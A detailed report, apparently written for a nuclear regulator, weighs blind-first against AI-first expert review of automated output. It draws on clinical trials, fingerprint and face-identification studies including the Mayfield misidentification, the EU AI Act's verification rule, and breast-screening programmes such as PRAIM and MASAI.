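Doctors in the Everett trial averaged 631 seconds per case in the AI-first group and 688 in the blind-first group, but the difference could be due to chance. Six doctors in the blind-first group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding these six, the blind-first group averaged 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the AI-first group, a statistically significant difference.

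AI-first review can save much more time when the output marks where experts should look. In Kim's experiment, radiologists took 179 seconds per scan without AI and 136 with it. A blind first read would give up most of that saving, since the radiologist would have to search the whole scan before seeing the marks. Searching less of the scan also makes an aneurysm the AI missed more likely to stay missed, although the radiologists in this experiment found more aneurysms with the AI (97% against 88%).

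Veterinary radiologists in the blind-first group liked the AI less than those in the AI-first group. They found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and the difference grew during the experiment. Asked to rate on a seven-point scale whether the AI had made them faster, they averaged 2.5, while the AI-first group averaged 4.2. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis feels like an interruption. But in the other trial, about 95% of the doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

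### Why the results differ

The AI's accuracy relative to the reviewer's probably matters most. In the Everett trial, GPT-4 alone averaged 87% on the cases, while doctors without AI averaged 75%. When the AI is that much better, almost anything that makes doctors follow it more, as AI-first review does, will raise their scores. The veterinary radiologists were also less accurate than their AI.

Experts who see a weak AI's advice can still make better choices than the AI. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A panel of five specialists had already rated every option. Always following the AI's recommendation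 would have meant making the best choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

These physicians were doing a form of AI-first review, so seeing poor output early does not always make experts' decisions equally poor. They chose the AI's exact treatment more often than physicians without AI did, and about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. But when the recommendation was poor, they often picked a neighbouring treatment, and those choices were much more likely to be among the best. Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

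Sivaraman and colleagues also tested vaguer advice, which they had expected to leave more room for independent thought. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider made the best choice 47.9% of the time, and those who saw only treatments to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. Neither group did better than physicians without AI. A regulator should not count on getting the benefits of blind-first review by making the system's conclusions less definite.

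The AI's error rate also differs widely between experiments. Pesapane and Dratsch each made about 30% of their AI's ratings wrong, and half of Kim's scans had a false mark. As in the lay experiments, so many errors may have kept reviewers more alert than they would be in practice. The Everett trial had no planted errors and GPT-4 made few of its own, so judging first had few chances to keep a reviewer from adopting one. A good nuclear review system would usually be right, like the AI in Everett's trial, but a regulator would want blind-first review to catch its rare errors, like the ones Pesapane planted.

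Another reason is that one score can combine opposite effects. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. With AI they correctly cleared 71 more healthy women but missed 23 more cancers, and their overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%. This is an improvement for anyone who looks only at accuracy or cares mainly about false alarms, but not for a regulator whose main fear is a missed flaw. The doctors' scores in the Everett trial have the same weakness, because they don't separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

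The experiments are also so small that chance could explain much of the disagreement. The intervals below for the two radiology experiments are rough calculations from the published figures. The interval for the breast radiologists is too narrow because it ignores that only six people produced all the readings.

| Outcome | AI-first | Blind-first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags accepted, right or wrong (Fogliato and colleagues) | 71% | 65% | 6 points (−2 to 14) |
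| Wrong ratings followed (AuntMinnieEurope) | 36.1% | 33.9% | 2 points (−8 to 12) |
| Diagnostic score (Everett and colleagues) | 85% | 82% | 3 points (−2 to 8) |

All three results are compatible with no difference, but also with differences large enough to matter. For example, blind-first review could cut the number of wrong ratings that radiologists follow by a third, or increase it slightly.

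### What a test with nuclear reviewers would need

None of these experts was reviewing an engineering document or computer code. Most were looking at images they could take in within minutes, where the main risk is overlooking something or doubting what they see. The written cases in the Everett trial come closer to a safety analysis, because the doctors had to weigh evidence and give reasons. But each case presented all the relevant facts in a short text, so the trial, like the lay experiments, could not show whether judging first leads to a wider search.

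A test with nuclear reviewers would have to give both groups the same output, produced in advance, and include cases in which the system wrongly reports "conforms". If AI-first reviewers accept 36% of wrong outputs, as in Pesapane's experiment, and blind-first review reduces this to 30%, researchers would need about 960 judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If every reviewer judged ten wrong outputs, that would take 96 reviewers per group, and more if some reviewers are consistently more trusting than others. Few regulators have that many specialists in a single subject, so they would probably have to pool their results or test reviewers from several subjects at once.

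## Evidence from fingerprint and face identification

Fingerprint examiners routinely check automated output. Software compares a print from a crime scene, called a latent print, with millions of prints on file and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones. An examiner then decides whether any of these candidates came from the same finger as the latent print. Face recognition software can search a database of photographs in much the same way.

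In 2004 the FBI's search system held the prints of more than 47 million people. An examiner marked selected features on the latent print, such as points where a ridge ends or splits, and the system returned up to 20 candidates with a similarity score for each. The system did not determine whether any candidate was a match, and most searches did not lead to one.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of fingerprints to the FBI through Interpol. The *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of an inquiry by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next.

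Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched three databases for one of the prints. The fourth of 20 candidates from the criminal database looked like a match. Green asked the unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two images side by side, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green concluded that the prints came from the same finger and, as was normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates.

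The candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the identification, and Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience. Massey knew that a colleague had already made the identification when he confirmed it on 19 March. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences as well as similarities. One found the comparison too difficult for the time available, and the other may have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing.

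The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Spanish police announced on 19 May that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left detention the next day, and the FBI apologised.

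### What the inquiry concluded

Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that ten of the 15 features Green had used to identify Mayfield later helped other examiners to identify Daoud. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and none of them was among the seven features Green had marked before the search. The inquiry concluded that Green had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print, reading blurred patches of the latent print as features that Mayfield's finger had.

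It also judged that Green would probably have avoided the error by documenting the clear features of the latent print before making a detailed comparison. This is a judgment in hindsight about one case, but it supports recording an initial assessment. It also suggests that the record should list specific features, since such a list would have exposed the five false ones and a note saying "good enough to identify" would not have.

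The inspector general was less sure that non-blind verification had contributed to the error. The FBI had already asked an international panel of seven fingerprint experts to review the case, and the panel blamed both the influence of the computer match and the later examiners' knowledge of Green's conclusion. The inspector general found too little evidence for the second cause. Massey had left no notes and declined an interview, and the court's expert, who had no reason to please the FBI, had made the same mistake.

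The expert's mistake shows that an examiner could go wrong without pressure from colleagues, but not that a blind examiner would have done so, because the expert, Kenneth Moses, also knew what the FBI had concluded. Moses later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners, the unit chief, admitted to being biased in the review by knowing Green's and Massey's conclusions. Wieners also said that no disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had needed resolving since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications.

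The inspector general also rejected the panel's view that examiners had too much faith in the software. Mayfield was only the fourth candidate on the list, and Green had searched for at least seven other prints from Spain without declaring a match. But the inquiry did find a danger in searching millions of prints, which turns up the ones most likely to confuse an examiner. A close but wrong candidate is therefore much more likely than when detectives name a suspect. One panel member had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search. The inquiry does not give the share of all comparisons that started with a computer search, so it is unclear how much riskier such searches are.

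An AI system could create the same problem in nuclear review even if it draws no conclusion. If a reviewer asks it for evidence that a valve meets a standard, it will search for the passages that most resemble such evidence. It might return a near match, such as the test record for an earlier model of the valve. A reviewer who already knows which model, test and date to look for is more likely to notice the difference.

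### How the order of candidates affects examiners

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects the examiner's decision. The researchers slipped 160 latent prints into the normal work of each of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The examiners had to judge every candidate, which made 55,200 comparisons.

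The examiners failed to identify 27% of the true matches, partly because the researchers had chosen latent prints of medium and low quality. The rate was 26% when the match was at the top of the candidate list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom, and these differences were not statistically significant. However, the examiners spent longest on the top candidate. When they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list than one at the top. This difference was much smaller for slower comparisons.

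The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. Up to 37 of these may have been clicking mistakes. The list order may not have caused the rest, because the top candidates were probably also the most similar to the latent print.

Two further experiments of about the same size gave mixed results. In one, examiners missed more true matches on shuffled lists than on unshuffled ones. In the other, neither shuffling nor the position of the match had a clear overall effect. The order of the list seems to affect how much effort examiners put into each candidate more reliably than it affects their answers.

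Order could matter more for reviewers who are free to stop early, as Green was. Suppose an AI system ranks 20 possible weaknesses in a safety analysis, and the reviewer works down the list until time runs out. The reviewer may never reach a serious problem ranked 15th. Once the initial assessment is on record, the regulator could show the reviewer the 20 items in random order, or require a judgment on each one. Either would take more time than reading the top few.

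### How labels affect face matching

A definite verdict affects people's judgments more clearly than a place on a list does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The analysis covered 12 difficult pairs and the 343 volunteers who had correctly judged two easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which some were told came from a computer and the rest were told came from a human. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the other half.

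| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer would call them a match, but did not measurably reduce the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The volunteers' answers shifted towards the label even though they had both photographs in front of them, whereas the students in the flight simulator had apparently stopped checking their gauges.

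The labels had almost the same effect whether the volunteers believed a computer or a person had produced them, although 18% distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% distrusted a computer's. If nuclear reviewers react the same way, hiding the automated output will achieve little when they can still see a colleague's conclusion.

Asking people to disregard a label does not seem to work either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which a fictitious algorithm was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. Participants followed its labels despite instructions to ignore them. A regulator therefore can't replace blind-first review by telling reviewers to form their own view while the output is on the screen.

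Labels may matter most when the evidence is hard to read. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm's decisions swayed people more when the faces wore masks. For nuclear review, this again suggests that labels may sway reviewers most on judgments such as how a new material will age. But both experiments compared people who saw a label with people who didn't, or easier faces with harder ones. Neither tested whether judging before seeing the label reduces its influence on the final answer.

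### How many mistakes a second blind examiner would catch

In blind verification, the second examiner decides without ever seeing the first conclusion, so the two judgments stay fully independent.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reported a test in which examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching prints, and estimated that a second examiner working independently would have disagreed with 81% of these errors and repeated 19%. Out of 1,000 matching pairs, the first examiner would therefore miss 88, and the second would catch about 71 of those and miss 17. If their errors were independent, the second would miss only about eight. An overlap of 17 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 in the formula for overlapping misses given earlier, which is much closer to independence than to copying.

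When the same examiners looked at the prints again months later, they did not repeat 70% of their errors. Many errors were therefore ones the same person might correct on another day. A different examiner does better partly because a minority of examiners make a disproportionate share of the mistakes. A colleague chosen at random is therefore likely to be more accurate than the person who made the error.

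The 81% applies to missed matches, the opposite of the Mayfield error. Examiners generally take more care to avoid false identifications. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a palm-print test of 226 examiners with a false identification rate of 0.7% and a false exclusion rate of 9.5%. A blind verifier might be less effective against false identifications if they come from close lookalikes found by a database search, since these could deceive both examiners.

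*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a European study of firearms examiners' real casework, in which the odds of a disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if verifiers who knew the conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases, blind verifiers would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

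Real casework has no answer key, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the blind examiner rather than errors caught. Still, if knowing the first examiner's conclusion suppresses most disagreements, a laboratory can't treat the verifier's agreement as good evidence that the conclusion is right. *Assessing the foundations* calls non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives a false impression of independent support. It quotes an examiner who made a false identification in a proficiency test and reported that a colleague, who knew the conclusion, had verified it "without any further discussion".

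### How the FBI introduced blind verification

The FBI changed its procedures after the Mayfield case. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes two changes that resemble parts of blind-first review.

One laboratory routinely uses sequential unmasking, in which examiners document the latent print before they see any known prints. If they later rely on a feature they had not marked, they record it on a second photograph so that the original analysis stays intact. Some other laboratories do not require examiners to document the latent print first.

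The second is blind verification, which the FBI uses only for some conclusions. In ordinary verification, the verifier knows that a colleague has identified the print. The FBI adds a blind check when a case depends on a conclusion about a single print, because it considers false identifications most likely in those cases. It also requires one when examiners disagreed before the final identification.

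A supervisor selects the blind verifier from a different team, so the verifier is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier receives an unmarked photograph of the latent print and ordinary photographs of the known prints, because a screenshot from the search software would show that the computer had linked them. Blind verifiers also receive some cases in which the first examiner excluded the candidate or could not decide, so they can't assume that every case is a match. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the earlier conclusion.

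The FBI had considered adding decoy prints, but its staff found them difficult and slow to make. Regulators who plan to use seeded errors may face a similar problem. Changing one line of an AI system's output is easier than making a convincing fingerprint, but an error planted in a safety analysis still has to look plausible to a specialist and be possible to find.

When two FBI examiners disagree, they first discuss the case. If they still can't agree, it goes up through their managers and may reach a scientific panel. The inspector general had recommended using new examiners instead, because one examiner might talk the other into agreeing. A regulator faces the same choice when adjudicating disagreements, and a discussion before anyone else has looked at the case could undermine the independence the blind check was meant to provide.

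The follow-up review relied on interviews and documents, so it shows that a large laboratory could run blind verification but does not show how many errors the procedure prevented.

### Whether examiners need context

Hiding information could also cause mistakes. After the Mayfield case, Wieners and another FBI unit chief argued that the examiners would have avoided the error if they had seen the plastic bag. They believed the position of the prints showed a single grasp, with the disputed print coming from a right middle finger. Green had matched that print to Mayfield's left index finger, and had already ruled out Mayfield as the source of another print on the bag.

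The inspector general was not persuaded. The prints were some distance apart on the flattened bag, and nobody could reconstruct how it had been folded. The Spanish police did not conclude that one hand had left the prints until they had matched two of them to Daoud. Even if Green had started by searching for a right middle finger, the lack of a match would probably have led to a wider search and to Mayfield.

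Other context probably made the error harder to correct. By the time the Spanish police raised doubts, the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, facts that could not help them compare fingerprints. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about the identification of someone without that background.

Sequential unmasking answers the objection by delaying useful context instead of withholding it. An examiner could record the features of a print, then look at the bag and explain any change. This works well when the first task can be done without context, as comparing ridges can. It is harder in nuclear review, where an engineer can't judge a battery without knowing what equipment it supplies and how cold the room gets.

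### What European law requires

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation may not act on an identification made by a remote biometric system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

According to Recital 17 of the Act, these systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission gives the example of matching a person in a security camera picture against an indexed collection of pictures from the internet. A stadium entrance camera that people must step in front of does not count, because they are actively involved.

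The article does not require either person to be blind to the machine's result. Its wording seems to imply that they know it, since they have to confirm an identification the system has made. "Separately" suggests that each person should do their own check, but the article does not require the second to be unaware of the first's conclusion. At the FBI, Green and Massey each examined Mayfield's print and reached the same wrong answer, so two confirmations can offer less protection than they appear to.

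The figures from Howard and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a visible result could increase errors when two people review a case. Their volunteers wrongly matched 19% of non-matching pairs without a label and 25% with the label "same person". If two such people made errors independently, both would accept a wrong match about 3.6% of the time without the label and 6.3% with it. A visible wrong result would then raise the error rate by about three-quarters for two reviewers, compared with about a third for one. Trained staff should do better, but both reviewers are likely to misjudge the same difficult faces, so their errors would not be fully independent.

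An organisation could go beyond the legal minimum by giving each person the picture and several candidates, without scores or any sign of which one the system ranked highest. The Act allows exceptions to the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule does not apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements for the group that includes remote biometric identification will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

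## What happens in routine use: breast screening and medication checks

Breast screening has the longest record of using a procedure close to blind-first review. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first software for finding possible cancers on mammograms. It approved the software as a second reader, meaning that radiologists were to read the images unaided before consulting the software's marks. A radiologist could recall a woman for more tests because of a mark, but was not to drop an existing suspicion because a mark was absent.

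The software spread quickly once Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms for women on Medicare.

### Why the first detection software disappointed

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers detected went from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

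In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without the software. But the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms each way caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference.

Poor software explains part of this. Programs of that period put two or more false marks on a typical examination, and only about five women in 1,000 had cancer. Radiologists therefore had to dismiss about 2,000 false marks for every five cancers, and they would have found most of those cancers without the software. That many false marks would lead to extra false alarms and few extra cancers detected, which is roughly what Fenton found.

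It does not explain why detection would fall. If radiologists read each image as carefully as they would have without the software, and never dropped a suspicion because the software hadn't marked it, the second look could only increase the number of cancers found. So if the drop was real, the software must have changed how they worked. Some may have switched on the marks early, or treated an unmarked image as clear, which would be an omission error. Others may have followed the prescribed order but read less carefully because they knew the software would check after them. The drop could also be an artefact, since the same radiologist may have seen different kinds of patients at facilities with and without the software.

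Neither study recorded when radiologists switched on the marks, and neither included a comparison group told to look at the marks first. The results therefore can't show whether looking at the marks second helped, only that telling radiologists to do so did not make a weak tool useful. A nuclear regulator using the nine-step procedure would have the missing record in its log.

### Hiding one reader's decision from another

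In many European screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. Some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second and others don't, so researchers can compare the two approaches across far more cases than in any experiment. The first opinion comes from a person, but in the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels had almost the same effect whether people thought they came from a person or a computer.

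*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader and showed only the word "Entered". When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her an estimated 69.8% of the time if blind to that decision and 74.7% of the time if able to see it.

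Seeing the first reader's decision influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall the woman. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not, so seeing that a colleague had found nothing apparently did not make second readers less alert. This is mildly encouraging about omission errors, but first readers clear about 95% of women, so "no recall" gives the second reader little information. An AI system's "conforms", with citations to the supporting pages, would probably be more persuasive.

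Blinding the second reader slightly reduced the number of women recalled, from 4.16% to 3.96%. The programme found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Arbitration helps explain the drop in recalls. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, and blind second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls, compared with 33.0% for those who knew the first reader's decision. More cases therefore went to arbitration, where some of the women were cleared.

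Cooper and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinding there increased both recalls and the share of cancers detected. The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to settle the same kinds of disagreement retrospectively.

| Programme | Rule for disagreements | Women recalled (blind / not blind) | Cancers caught (blind / not blind) |
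|---|---|---|---|
| England | Third reader or group decides | 3.96% / 4.16% | 82.4% / 82.6% |
| Netherlands | Recall the woman | 3.3% / 2.9% | 83.1% / 75.5% |
| Netherlands, in retrospect | Third reader decides | 2.2% / 2.3% | 76% / 72.7% |

In the Dutch figures, blind readers caught 83.1% of cancers when either of them could trigger a recall, but only 76% when a third reader could overrule the one who wanted a recall. Theory predicts this trade-off between a tiebreaker and a rule that lets any objection keep a case open. A regulator that fears missed flaws more than needless queries would lose much of the benefit of blind review if its adjudicators closed disagreements too readily.

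The English comparison is weakened because centres mostly chose for themselves whether to blind. Second readers recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women when blind, but the first readers of the same cases also recalled 0.26 points fewer, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. More than half of the gap may therefore reflect differences between centres. At the six centres that used both methods, the odds of recall were 12% lower with blinding, similar to the result in the full data.

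A blind second reader can still find a substantial number of cancers that the first reader missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 mammograms. About 13% of the additional women recalled had cancer, compared with 21% of those recalled by the first reader, so a larger share of the additional recalls were false alarms.

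Blinding is often easy to get around, even in programmes that use it. Second readers in the English study could look up the first decision in the paper notes, although they rarely had time. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems also let second readers unblind themselves. A nuclear reviewer under pressure to finish might do the same if they controlled the setting that reveals the automated output.

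### An alert after a "normal" verdict

German screening centres have used modern AI in a way that resembles blind-first review more closely. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose between ordinary software and a viewer with AI made by Vara, a company that took part in the study.

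The AI viewer included what the researchers call a safety net. When the AI rated an examination highly suspicious, the viewer showed no alert while the radiologist read the images. If the radiologist then judged them normal, the viewer showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

In a group of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read each woman's mammograms with the AI viewer. The AI rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious, and the viewer showed an alert for 2,233 of these because the radiologist had called them normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group.

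This is good evidence that experts can still revise an initial verdict. The radiologists changed their minds after 48% of alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who judged first in the earlier experiment revised only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI's flags. The alert's design may explain much of the difference. It appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations, pointed to a specific location and required a response. A nuclear review system could likewise reserve its most prominent warnings for serious disagreements.

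Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. The researchers plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5.7 cancers and 38.3 recalls without AI. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than the rise in detection suggests. The comparison group had no AI, so the study can't show whether an alert before the first verdict would have worked better or worse.

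### How the worklist gave away the AI's view

PRAIM was blind-first only for the AI's alarms. The system also tagged about 57% of examinations as clearly normal, and radiologists could see these tags in the worklist before opening a case. They could also open a list of only the examinations tagged normal and read them one after another.

The researchers learned partway through that some radiologists used the AI viewer for the tagged examinations, then switched to ordinary software for the rest. One reason was that the AI viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious images. This left the AI group with more of the easy cases, so the researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that corrected for the imbalance. A leak can therefore spoil the evaluation of a procedure as well as the reviews themselves.

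Radiologists could also learn something from a missing tag. Every alert came from an untagged examination, so a radiologist who saw no tag knew that the chance of an alert was about 4%, compared with zero for a tagged examination.

It is harder to tell whether the tags made radiologists careless. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (2.3 per 10,000). A lower rate in the AI group is what one would expect if "normal" tags discouraged searching, but the numbers are small enough that the difference might be chance, and radiologists had chosen which cases to read with the AI viewer. They referred tagged examinations for discussion at almost the same rate in both groups, 5.2% and 5.1%, which is some evidence against carelessness.

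The PRAIM arrangement is the reverse of what a nuclear regulator needs, because reassurance is the output that most needs hiding from the reviewer. A regulator could use the alert but would have to remove the tags, so reviewers would no longer save time on files the system had cleared.

The alert is also attracting interest elsewhere. The 2026 editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* discusses a French study that used AI as a "safety-net reader" for mammograms radiologists had classified as normal or benign.

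### When radiologists see the output first

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that AI-first review can work well in routine use. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and marks on the more suspicious images.

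In the trial's first results, as summarised by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists with AI found 20% more cancers, while the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. Veronica Hernström and colleagues later reported that, across the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

A follow-up published in 2026 also counted interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. If radiologists had missed many cancers because they trusted low AI scores, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. The result doesn't rule out some omission errors, but the AI's help must have outweighed them.

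MASAI tested two uses of AI together. The AI determined how many people read each mammogram and also showed them its output, so the examinations most likely to contain cancer got the most attention. As in PRAIM, the comparison group had no AI, so the trial does not show whether a blind first read followed by the same scores and marks would have found more cancers or fewer.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and it and the remaining radiologist judged cases independently. A consensus discussion settled the flagged cases. Together with PRAIM and MASAI, the study allows a rough comparison of the three ways to order the judgments.

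| Study | When radiologists learned the AI's view | Cancers found, compared with no AI | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Alarms after a "normal" verdict, but "normal" tags beforehand | 17.6% more | 2.5% fewer |
| MASAI, first results | Before or during reading | 20% more | 2.2%, against 2.0% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | At the consensus discussion | 4% more | 4% fewer |

The three procedures can't be ranked from this table because the studies differed in other ways. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with the AI, whereas PRAIM kept both and added the AI. The software, the countries and the rules for recalling women also differed. The table does show that programmes have found more cancers with AI under quite different orders, so the order is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain.

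Independent review also shifted some of the work and bias to the people who settled disagreements. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, note that ScreenTrustCAD increased arbitration by 38%. They also cite a later analysis of the study, which found that participants in consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to radiologists' flags. An adjudicator at a nuclear regulator might similarly side with a colleague over a machine before looking at the reasons.

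### Second readers who knew the first opinion

Sossavi's own experiment examined how second readers treat an opinion they can see. It was a simulation using old mammograms from 220 women, a much higher share of whom had cancer than in normal screening. Four radiologists acted as second readers. Each saw the first reader's marks, which came from the AI in half of the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. In a random half of the cases, the second reader also learned whether the AI or a radiologist had made the marks.

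As the first reader, the AI caught about as many cancers as the radiologists (84%) but correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The second readers removed many of the AI's false marks, but their final decisions were still less accurate after the AI's reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%).

Second readers corrected false alarms more often than missed cancers. Across all cases, they rejected 193 of the 394 false alarms they saw but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Every second reader saw the marks from the start, so the experiment did not measure how many more cancers a blind reader would have found. For a nuclear reviewer, the 32 cancers that both readers missed are the more worrying result, because nothing on the screen drew attention to them.

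When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI rather than a human. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists scrutinised the AI more closely. Some of the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but 21% of those on benign masses.

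Telling second readers that the marks came from the AI raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. This weakens the case for hiding the source of each assessment from an adjudication panel. Hiding it may prevent the panel from treating the AI unfairly, but it also removes a useful reason to check. A panel that knows what kinds of mistake the system tends to make can't look for them unless it knows which assessment is the system's.

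The second readers were also sometimes too sceptical of the AI. They rejected 13 of its correct cancer marks, roughly 8% of those they saw, but none of the radiologists' correct marks. This under-reliance occurred without a blind first read, so early commitment can't always be the cause.

### AI that drafts the report

Some companies now want radiologists to start with more than a score or a mark. Aidoc, an Israeli company, is developing First Read, a system that interprets an image and drafts the whole report. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports results that Aidoc released on 30 November. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports on CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies that were probably clinically important in 2.4% of CT reports written with the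 system and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

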